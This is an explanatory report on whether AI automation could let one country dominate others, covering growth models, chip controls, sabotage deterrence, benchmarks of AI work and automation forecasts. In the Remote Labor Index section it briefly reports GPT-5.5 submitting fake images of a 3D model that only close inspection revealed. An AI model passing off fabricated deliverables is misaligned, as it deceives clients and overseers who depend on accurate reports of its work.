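| 1 year | 30 percent |
| 3 years | 40 percent |
| 5 years | 52 percent |
| 10 years | 77 percent |
| 20 years | 97 percent |

If the other countries then automate and also grow by 30 percent a year, the leader's share stops rising but doesn't fall. A head start of a few months would therefore hardly matter, but a ten-year one would be overwhelming.

Short head starts matter more if growth is explosive. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) uses the equation

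*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is output at the start and *k* is a constant. An economy that follows this equation grows faster the bigger it gets. Take two economies that don't trade with each other. One produces 60 percent of their combined output and initially grows by 6 percent a year, and the other produces 40 percent and grows by 4 percent. The larger one's share reaches 69 percent after 10 years and 86 percent after 15. Its output becomes infinite in the seventeenth year, so the equation must fail before then.

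But countries trade, and a trading bloc grows like a single large economy. If every country got the technology at once, the countries that produce the 75 percent of world output outside the leader could trade with each other and outgrow it. Forethought concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. At the growth rates in the table, a country that started with a quarter would need a head start of almost five years to pass half.

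Forethought thinks the United States could plausibly come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. The United States and its allies already produce more than half. But Britain is a weak precedent for permanent dominance, because other countries industrialized and overtook it.

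Members of a winning bloc might also worry that a majority within it would go on to outgrow the rest. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Forethought doubts that this worry would deter a bloc with a shared ideology, or a single country whose government could stop any part from breaking away.

Even a huge economic lead does not guarantee power over other countries. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the American research organization RAND, Sytsma (2026) points out that the political and military effects would depend on institutions, deterrence and strategy. Growth alone would bring dominance only if the lead lasted and the government turned the extra output into weapons or influence that rivals couldn't offset.

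### Armed forces without soldiers

A country of five million people can't keep a million soldiers in the field for long without emptying its workplaces. A million robots would cost it $30 billion if each body cost $30,000, as Binder assumes, or $200 billion at $200,000 each, which is closer to today's price for humanoids. Weapons and ammunition would be extra. Money and factories would then limit the size of an army, and a government could go to war without risking many of its own citizens' lives.

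For this to work, the machines have to fight without human help, even when an enemy jams their communications or feeds them false information. If a person must approve every strike, the number of trained people still limits the force. The country also has to replace destroyed machines at least as fast as its enemy does. This favors states such as China, at least early on, because they already have large manufacturing industries and can build new factories quickly.

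### A lead in weapons research

Automated research could turn a small head start into a large technological advantage. If technology advanced ten times as fast as it does now, a six-month lead would give a country weapons that its rival would need five years to develop at today's pace.

Leaders would also have less time to react. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines a sped-up century in which the Second World War lasts about seven months, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been much riskier.

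Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, give missile defenses, drones and highly destructive cyberweapons as examples of what such research might produce. They consider the ability to keep inventing weapons faster than rivals more important than any one of them. But the leading state would still have to test each new design, build enough of the weapons and put them into service before others catch up, so slow manufacturing could erase a lead in research. A new weapon would also have to overcome nuclear retaliation to give its owner complete dominance.

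### Whether rivals could catch up by copying

Forethought regards copying as the strongest objection to its argument. Followers can imitate technology that the leader has to discover, which is partly how Japan and China grew so quickly in the twentieth century. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. When a company sells access to its AI, customers can train their own models on the answers, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart.

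Trade would spread the technology further. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by helping foreign firms use those factories and workers. A German manufacturer might use American AI to redesign its machines and build robots, but the robots would be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that made the United States richer. Forethought thinks a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort to restrict such trade, most likely by a group of allies trying to exclude authoritarian rivals.

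In the online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a reader argues that leaks would largely stop once AI did the research, because no human would know the important secrets and no human spy could join the team. This is a good argument about secret projects but a less convincing one about products on sale, since a country that kept all its best technology secret would give up much of the profit.

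Sytsma models the contest between leaders and followers, assuming that AI can fully replace human labor. A lead shrinks as technology spreads and as the follower adopts AI more widely. But using AI also generates experience that improves it, and better AI encourages wider use. If there is enough hardware, the lead grows by itself when

β*ρ* > (rate at which the technology lead fades) × (rate at which the adoption lead fades)

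where β is how strongly wider use improves the technology and *ρ* is how strongly better technology widens its use. Suppose the two leads would fade by 15 and 20 percent a year on their own, which makes the right-hand side 0.03. If β and *ρ* are both 0.2, their product is 0.04 and the lead grows. If both are 0.15, the product is about 0.02 and the follower catches up. This could happen even if AI never improved itself.

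Sytsma then ran thousands of simulations with different assumptions. The follower caught up in about 20 percent of them. In another 39 to 62 percent, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment adjusted, the leader became 100 times as rich within 20 years. In the rest, the gap was widening but averaged only about 30 percent after 20 years.

These percentages are shares of simulations, not probabilities of real outcomes. Sytsma let the technology gap's own yearly growth rate take any value from −0.30 to 0.50 with equal likelihood, so five-eighths of the simulations included the assumption that a technology lead widens by itself. Among the hundredfold cases, 96 percent included it. The simulations are therefore better evidence about what makes a lead last than about how likely it is to last.

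### Ding's case for adoption over invention

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain more economic power from using a major technology widely than from inventing it first. His example in Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race* (2022) is machine tools. Britain, France and Germany were scientifically ahead of the United States in the late nineteenth century, but American industry adopted the tools more widely. Britain trained too few mechanical engineers, and German engineers had weak links to industry. The United States had founded many universities that taught practical engineering, and the total number of universities rose from fewer than 20 to more than 100 within a few decades.

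Adoption also takes a long time. Ding told the *South China Morning Post* that electricity raised American productivity only about four decades after the first dynamo (interview excerpted in *China vs. USA*, 2026). The Soviet Union was a leading innovator in electricity, but the United States had spread it more widely by 1970. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), Ding therefore urges the United States to prepare for a "diffusion marathon" instead of a sprint to AGI.

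Ding's theory doesn't clearly favor China. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024) presents Ding's finding that China is much worse at adopting technology than at inventing it. But China's leaders may have the right goal. Chan (2026) told Congress in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that they want to use AI as a powerful general-purpose technology and are not trying to reach AGI.

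The historical pattern may not hold for full automation. Electricity spread slowly partly because people had to learn how to redesign factories around it, but AI that could do every task could do that redesign itself. Four decades is therefore probably too long an estimate for its spread. Wide adoption would still matter, because a country gets richer only from automation it uses. Ding (2023) made clear to the Senate, in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, that his argument is mainly about economic competition, so it applies less to a sudden lead in weapons.

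### Chips, minerals and the gap in 2026

A stolen model is of little use without chips to run it. After full automation, much of a country's workforce would run on chips. If two countries had the same model, the one with five times as much computing power could run five times as many AI workers. Chip controls would then limit how much work a rival could do, as well as how quickly it could train new models.

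No country can make advanced chips alone. The most advanced ones depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and factories run by Taiwan's TSMC. Forethought imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third, which would leave the leader's share of world output unchanged. But the losses would probably be unequal, and a leader that relied heavily on foreign chips could lose its advantage. China has leverage like that of the chip suppliers because it refines most of the world's rare earths, which go into the motors of robots and drones.

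Chinese models were close behind American ones in 2026. Mozilla estimated that Chinese models that anyone can download were four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In July, Shen's *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026) reported that some analysts thought Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, could reduce the lag to weeks. Bloomberg Intelligence measured a performance gap of 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October the gap was around 3 percent, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state-owned China Daily.

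A percentage gap on tests can't be converted into months. The comparisons also cover only released models, while OpenAI and Anthropic got some of their best mathematical results from internal ones, so the gap between the strongest systems may be larger. If the gap is four months, it would be too short to change shares of world output much at steady growth rates. But if technology were advancing ten times as fast, a four-month lead would amount to more than three years of weapons research.

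Chinese companies could get around American export controls by renting advanced chips in foreign data centers. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 now requires licenses for such chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). It is too early to know whether that will happen.

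Sytsma's simulations suggest that restrictions work best against leads built on investment and widespread use. When a trailing bloc acted after the leader had become five times as rich, strong restrictions on the leader's chips, supply chains and construction prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of cases without self-improving AI, but in only 12 percent of cases with it. Acting earlier generally helped. These figures don't measure the effect of the current American controls, which the leader imposes on the follower.

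### Nuclear weapons and sabotage

A country with 1 percent of world output could still deter one with 90 percent if it could destroy the larger country's cities. To escape this threat, the larger country would have to destroy nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons before launch or stop them in flight. If 200 warheads were launched and a defense had a 99 percent chance of stopping each one, it would have only a 13 percent chance of stopping them all, assuming failures are independent. Raising that to 90 percent would require about a 99.95 percent chance of stopping each warhead.

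Hendrycks and colleagues worry that superintelligence could nevertheless produce weapons that undo nuclear deterrence. They expect rivals to sabotage a project before it gets that far, and call the resulting standoff *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM). States would start with covert cyberattacks and could escalate as far as physical strikes on data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that such threats are credible because large data centers are hard to hide underground, AI companies have weak security, and chip supply chains are fragile.

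Critics doubt that the threat would deter anyone. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage would still slow the project, make the country spend money on protection, and reveal how determined the country was. They reasonably defend sabotage as a way to gain time, but they concede much of the objection. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also predicts that deterrence would slow AI development but not stop it for good. It adds that if countries protected their projects well against cyberattacks, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

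Rivals also have to know when to act. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research as one red line. David Abecassis, another critic, warns that AI could then advance to superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put this at months or years. Recognizing that a rival had crossed the line might be harder than responding in time. AI has been taking over research gradually, so there may be no clear moment when it becomes fully autonomous. A government relying on spies could easily strike too early or too late.

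War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* finds little public evidence that the Chinese state sees an AGI breakthrough as a serious medium-term threat. Without that fear, China would have little reason to threaten sabotage, although a dramatic American advance could change its view.

Two of the critics have since proposed alternatives. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt, so that the country has less need for an all-out race. Resilience doesn't require a rival's cooperation, but it can't protect a country from a weapon it has no defense against, so it works best if being first brings only a limited advantage.

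### Countries with little computing power

Most countries have no leading AI company and few advanced chips. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* warns that full automation could permanently deprive them of economic and political leverage. Those that now attract factories because their wages are low would lose that advantage once robots cost less than their workers. They might have to rent AI from a foreign company, whose government could cut off access during a dispute.

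The position of countries that buy AI from abroad would depend on what else they had to sell. If several AI companies competed for customers, a country with factories, energy or minerals could keep much of the gain from using AI, but a single supplier could charge monopoly prices. Natural resources alone would earn too little to support most countries unless they became much scarcer. The Netherlands and Taiwan have more leverage than their size suggests because other countries need their chip technology, but they could lose that leverage if the leading powers no longer needed them.

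MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centers and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties. A foreign government would find it harder to switch off a data center on a country's own territory than a rented service, but the data center's owner would still need replacement chips. Smaller countries would therefore have to secure these arrangements while leading powers still needed their factories, workers and markets.

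The leaders might also take resources that nobody owns yet, such as the sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth. Forethought suggests that a country with a temporary lead could make it permanent by claiming most of the energy and materials in the solar system. If countries claimed resources only in proportion to their output, existing inequalities would persist but not grow. Countries that had already fallen far behind could then no longer count on catching up once the leaders reached the limits of technology.

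## How much human work AI does in late 2026

No AI system in late 2026 could do every economically valuable task, and how close the best ones came depends on the measure. The best systems could often finish well-defined programming tasks that would take a skilled person more than a day. The best model delivered acceptable work 41 percent of the time on a set of complete freelance projects. Most American occupations had some workers who used AI, but in most of those occupations, fewer than half of the workers did.

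### Time horizons

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes half the time. The length is how long a skilled person takes, and the AI itself is usually several times faster. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the group hires professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each AI model then tries every task six times, and METR fits a curve that can take the form

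chance of success = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the time people need, *h* is the model's horizon, and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. By November 2026 it was up to 27 hours, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. METR had to add harder tasks to measure horizons this long, because its earlier set gave unreliable results above 16 hours.

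Employers usually need a model to succeed more than half the time. If *k* is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks that take people 6 hours and 45 minutes, but 99 percent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. Tasks of similar length also vary a lot in how hard they are for a model. GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

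The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. The horizons, however, could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that a tenfold increase in task length was much easier for AI from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

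METR warns that a long horizon doesn't mean an AI can do a job. The people it hires know as little about the project as a new employee would, so an experienced colleague might finish the same task much faster. A computer can score most of the tasks, while real work is messier and often involves other people. The tasks also cover a narrow range of subjects. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other areas, including self-driving and computer use, and METR expects horizons across all paid work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

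The November update included some tasks that need judgment, and the models did badly on them. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Data from inside AI companies support the same conclusion. With *k* at 1, a 27-hour horizon implies 90 percent success on three-hour tasks, but OpenAI's agents completed only 46 percent of research tasks of about that length. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80 percent success and finds that METR-style estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam derived the METR-style estimates from models' general capability scores,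 so the exact ratios are uncertain, but a gap this large is hard to explain by measurement error alone.

### Whole projects and professional tasks

The *Remote Labor Index* tests whether AI can complete an entire paid project. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from 240 real jobs done by freelancers on the website Upwork, in 23 fields including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human graders compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

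The best score rose from 2.5 percent in October 2025 to 16.1 percent in July 2026, according to 冷眸. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Hinchcliffe, *The Looming Labor Cliff*, 2026). Some of the improvement up to July came from the setup around the model. A second AI agent inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes, and the top model could spend $150 on each project, compared with $50 for its rivals.

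The freelancers' projects were worth about $600 each on average. As a rough estimate, if a client spent the full $150 on every project and 16 percent of the results were acceptable, each acceptable one would cost about $930. At 41 percent and the same budget, it would cost about $360. AI would then be cheaper on average, if the client could tell good work from bad without spending much time.

When the organizers tried AI graders, the graders overstated GPT-5.5's score almost threefold. In one 3D modeling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of its model, which a grader could detect only by opening the file and examining the geometry. A client who has to check the work this way is still doing part of it. The index also leaves out physical work and covers single projects rather than jobs that people hold for years.

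Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own employees' work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The models had to gather context and use tools, as staff do. The two best models met about 65 percent of the grading criteria (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). A later round tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Eleven tasks at one research group are a small sample, but few other tests hold AI to the standard an employer uses.

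Other studies have professionals judge shorter pieces of work. OpenAI's GDPval does this for tasks from a few dozen occupations. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) covers roughly ten times as many. Workers rated AI's answers to thousands of realistic, at least partly text-based tasks from their own jobs. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it as minimally sufficient without edits. On tasks that take people three to four hours, the success rate of leading models rose from about 50 percent in mid-2024 to 65 percent in the third quarter of 2025.

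AI's success rate depends heavily on the standard used to judge its work. Mertens and colleagues fit curves to the results of all their models, old and new. On those curves, about 63 percent of answers to one-hour tasks are minimally sufficient, 52 percent are at least average, and 28 percent are superior. Legal tasks had the lowest success rate of any job family, at 47 percent.

In autumn 2025, AI succeeded at about two thirds of several-hour text tasks but only one in 40 freelance projects, with humans judging success in both cases. The main difference is what the AI had to deliver. A written answer can be good enough despite a few weak paragraphs, but a freelance project might require a working set of drawings, video or 3D files, where one serious mistake makes the whole delivery useless.

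Task length affects AI's success much less in these studies than in METR's. Mertens and colleagues find that making a task ten times as long lowers the chance of success only from 60 percent to about 52 percent, and on the Remote Labor Index, longer projects were not reliably harder. Outside software, managers therefore can't use a task's length to decide whether to give it to AI.

### How much of all work is within reach

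Task-exposure studies rate every task in the economy, including those that nobody has tested. In *Measuring AI's Economic Reach*, Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026) used three AI models to classify 23,850 work activities across 923 American occupations. They gave each activity separate ratings for how much thinking it requires, how physically hard it is, and whether laws or professional rules restrict the use of AI. Repairing a heating system, for example, involves a difficult but purely mental diagnosis and then manual work in an awkward space.

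| Share of American labor time | Status in March 2026 |
|---|---|
| 40.2 percent | Within AI's reach, with no physical or legal barrier |
| 11.5 percent | Restricted by professional standards |
| 8.0 percent | Restricted by law |
| 0.1 percent | Requires a human to take moral responsibility |
| About 40 percent | Needs physical action or expert-level thinking |

An activity counted as within reach if AI could cut the time a worker spends on it by at least half. This is a much lower bar than AI doing the activity without human help. If AI saved exactly half the time on every activity within reach, it would save 20 percent of all labor time, and people would still take part in each of those activities.

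The cutoff for thinking may already be too low. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga counted ordinary judgment as within AI's reach, but not the kind that takes a specialist years to learn, and AI has since proved theorems that specialists could not. AI models produced the ratings, although the researchers checked them against human ratings and licensing records. Rival exposure measures disagree most about the occupations they rate as most exposed.

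Jobs that seem to need a human, such as a judge's, are prominent in debates about full automation, but on this estimate they make up only 0.1 percent of all work. The figure excludes work where customers prefer a person, and the other two restricted groups are almost 200 times as large.

### Robots and driverless cars

Robots do best where engineers can control the surroundings. Agility Robotics' humanoid, Digit, succeeds at 98 percent of its tasks in Amazon's warehouses and costs an estimated $10 to $12 an hour to run, according to Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga. That is well below normal American warehouse pay, but a robot that fails at one task in 50 still needs someone nearby. Farm work is more varied, but in 2025 Harvest CROO announced a machine that could pick strawberries as well as commercial crews. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga think reliable robots for construction, medical procedures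 and vehicle repair are still years away.

General-purpose AI models are also getting better at controlling robots. Hinchcliffe reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent and GPT-6 Astra 29.8 percent in RoboDojo, a simulation in which a model handles objects with two robot arms. Anthropic ran this test itself. Simulated objects also don't slip, bend or break in all the ways that real ones do, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the same models would do in a kitchen.

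Driving is the physical job that machines have taken over most visibly. Waymo's driverless cars gave more than half a million rides a week in November 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million miles, its cars were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The analysis covers only the places and conditions in which the company chooses to operate.

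Unusual situations still cause trouble for self-driving cars. On November 11, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says nobody was hurt, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but kept its cars running on city streets. Carscoops reported that by the end of the month Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one without a fix. Human drivers crash more often than Waymo's cars, but they would rarely try to get around patrol cars holding back traffic.

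### How much people use AI

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed picture of AI at work. Four times between August 2025 and May 2026, the researchers surveyed about 5,000 American adults. Workers saw a list of the ten most important tasks in their occupation, picked the ones they do, and then marked the ones they regularly use generative AI for.

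| Share of workers who use AI | Occupations | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| More than 20 percent | Four in five | Two in five |
| More than 70 percent | One in six | None |

Bick and colleagues call this adoption "widespread but shallow". It is highest in management, finance and computing, and lowest in personal services and in tasks that are manual or involve direct contact with people. Even those figures overstate automation, because they count a worker who asks AI to improve one paragraph of a report the same as one who has it write the whole report.

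Exposure scores predict AI use only moderately well, explaining between 5 and 53 percent of the differences between occupations, depending on the score. Office clerks, for example, use AI less than their exposure suggests, and Bick and colleagues suspect that privacy rules and limited technical skills are the reason. People who do nearly identical work also differ a lot in how much they use AI. Those who already use it for one task are more likely to use it for others, so AI use could keep spreading to more tasks for years even if the models stopped improving.

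### Effects on output and jobs

AI use can increase activity much more than it increases finished work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. The weak-link argument predicts this gap, because somebody still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it. Releases could also have become larger or better, which a count would not show.

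Freelance markets react quickly because a client who can use AI instead doesn't post the job. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork from 2021 to early 2026. Demand in the categories most exposed to AI fell by about 7 percent, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). Freelancers' education, experience and ratings became less useful for predicting who got hired, while their hourly rate became more useful. One likely reason is that AI lets less skilled freelancers produce work similar to that of more skilled ones, so clients choose on price.

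Small and simple jobs have declined most. Upwork acknowledged that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less, and the number of entry-level projects fell by 29.3 percent in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1 percent for the whole market, according to 虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese news report. AI also created some work. The number of contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90 percent over a year, while average pay per contract fell by 13 percent, so total spending on them grew by about 65 percent. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, also finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours.

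The clearest signs in ordinary employment concern young people. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that US employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that total headcount has not discernibly fallen. Both results are consistent with employers keeping their existing staff and hiring fewer beginners.

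Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) reports that Statistics Canada found no broad sign that AI had substantially cut hiring, and that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. A weak economy alone could produce that pattern. It can't fully explain the American result, which compares young people in more and less exposed jobs, unless the more exposed industries were also doing worse for other reasons. None of the three studies shows machines replacing workers on a large scale.

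### Feasible, cheaper and done

Cost is one reason AI does less work than it can. On the tests in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, the model costs $26.54 and takes about 44 minutes per task at its highest setting. A worker paid $50 an hour earns that much in 32 minutes, so the model saves an employer a lot of money on a task that would take the worker a day, but is poor value for a ten-minute task that a cheaper model could do. Employers also pay for failed attempts and for checking the model's work. Where the law requires a professional to take responsibility, an employer who buys AI still has to pay the professional.

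| Kind of work | Feasible without help | Cheaper | Done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Many software tasks that take a day; 41 percent of freelance projects in one test; little work that depends on unusual judgment | AI for much routine writing, translation and coding; unclear for larger projects that need careful checking | AI helps in most occupations, but people remain involved in most of the work |
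| Physical | City driving and some warehouse work; not general repair, construction or nursing | Robots in some warehouses; people in most places where the work varies | Over half a million driverless rides a week; few humanoid robots |
| Socially restricted | Some of the reading, drafting and analysis | AI for first drafts, but the professional's pay remains | AI mostly assists, and a person keeps the authority |

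## Forecasts of full automation and how wording changes them

AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave machines a 50 percent chance of being able to do every task by 2047. Other researchers in the same survey were asked about every occupation, and they gave a 50 percent chance by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Forecasts of full automation depend heavily on the wording of the question, and some of the apparent disagreement between forecasters comes from answering different questions.

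### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has asked about both HLMI and full automation of labor since 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the first survey, which covered 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. HLMI is about machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Full automation of labor instead requires that all occupations be "fully automatable", meaning that "machines could be built to carry out the task better and more cheaply" than people could. In 2023, both questions also included an instruction to think about feasibility, not adoption.

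| Survey | 50 percent chance of HLMI | 50 percent chance of full automation of labor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Each researcher gave three answers, each pairing a year with a probability. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50 percent. It assigned the questions at random, so a difference between the two groups of researchers is unlikely to explain the gap between their forecasts.

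The gap is much smaller at lower probabilities. In the 2023 survey, the average forecast gave a 10 percent chance of HLMI by 2027 and of full automation of labor by 2037. The later dates are less reliable because half of the researchers gave probabilities only for fixed dates up to 50 years ahead. Their forecasts beyond the 2070s come from a curve fitted to their answers, which assumes that full automation is certain to happen eventually.

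### Why the answers differed

Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap, but they suggest several possible causes. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about occupations, people had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could take over. Respondents may have thought of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work. Or they may have ignored the instruction to predict when automation would be feasible, and predicted when employers would actually replace people.

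In *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a former AI Impacts employee finds none of these explanations fully satisfactory. The disruption explanation requires people to have read the wording very closely. The adoption explanation implies that employers would keep hiring people for more than 50 years after machines became better and cheaper. The writer's best guess is that people imagine a "task" as something narrow and well specified, while an occupation includes vaguer responsibilities. The survey's examples may have reinforced this, since researchers expected surgery and AI research to take longer to automate than any of the 39 specific tasks. Asking the same people both questions would help test this idea.

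Some people combine the two results into a single date, 2073. This makes sense only if both questions mean the same thing and the difference between the results is noise. If people understood the questions as describing different events, 2073 is not a forecast of either one.

Smaller changes in wording also affect the forecasts. Half of the researchers estimated how long it would take for HLMI to have a 50 percent chance of arriving, and their answers averaged 17 years. The other half gave the probability of HLMI by certain years, and their answers implied a 50 percent chance in 34 years. Logically, both questions ask for the same belief. Nobody knows which produces more accurate answers, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight.

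Forecasters should expect an easier milestone sooner, and the results of an earlier survey fit that pattern. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was between 2040 and 2050.

The AI Impacts results are now mainly of historical interest. In 2023, researchers expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals and 27 years to solve long-standing open problems. AI had done both by October 2026, when it proved the Unique Games Conjecture. When researchers named an occupation that machines would take over last, their most common answers were also in computing and mathematics. These mistakes suggest that the dates for cognitive work were much too late, but they don't show that the date for wiring a house was.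 AI Impacts has since published a 2024 survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

### Two earlier forecasts

Karnofsky's 2016 estimate of at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036 was not bold by the standards of the time. In that year's AI Impacts survey, the average forecast gave a 10 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2025 and of full automation of labor by 2036. Both milestones are stricter than transformative AI as Karnofsky defined it. A single outcome can't show whether a 10 percent forecast was right, but few current forecasters would give a probability that low, and the estimate was high enough to justify Open Philanthropy's decision to take the possibility seriously.

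Ajeya Cotra, then a colleague of Karnofsky's, tried in 2020 to derive a date from the cost of computing. Cotra's draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, has three main steps:

- Estimate how much computing it would take to train a transformative model, using biology as a guide. The lowest estimate is roughly what a human brain does between birth and adulthood, about 10^24 operations. The highest is what all nervous systems did over the course of evolution, about 10^41.
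- Project how quickly computing gets cheaper, algorithms get more efficient and training budgets grow.
- Find the probability that someone can afford the training run by each year.

The median forecast was about 2050. The method's assumptions are explicit, so a critic can change one and see how the date shifts. But its estimates of the computing required differ by a factor of 10^17, and training an AI model may not resemble either childhood or evolution.

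In 2022 Cotra moved the median forecast to about 2040, partly because of a change in definition. The original report described a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does. By 2022 Cotra thought that automating most of the work in machine learning research would be enough, because it would speed up the rest.

Forecasts on the site Metaculus also moved earlier. The median date for the announcement of the first general AI system went from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025, according to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025).

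### Forecasts of capability in 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record in forecasting contests. In April and May 2026, it asked about a commercial AI system that outperforms 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this on at least 90 percent of each occupation's useful non-physical tasks and cost no more than five times as much as human labor.

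In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

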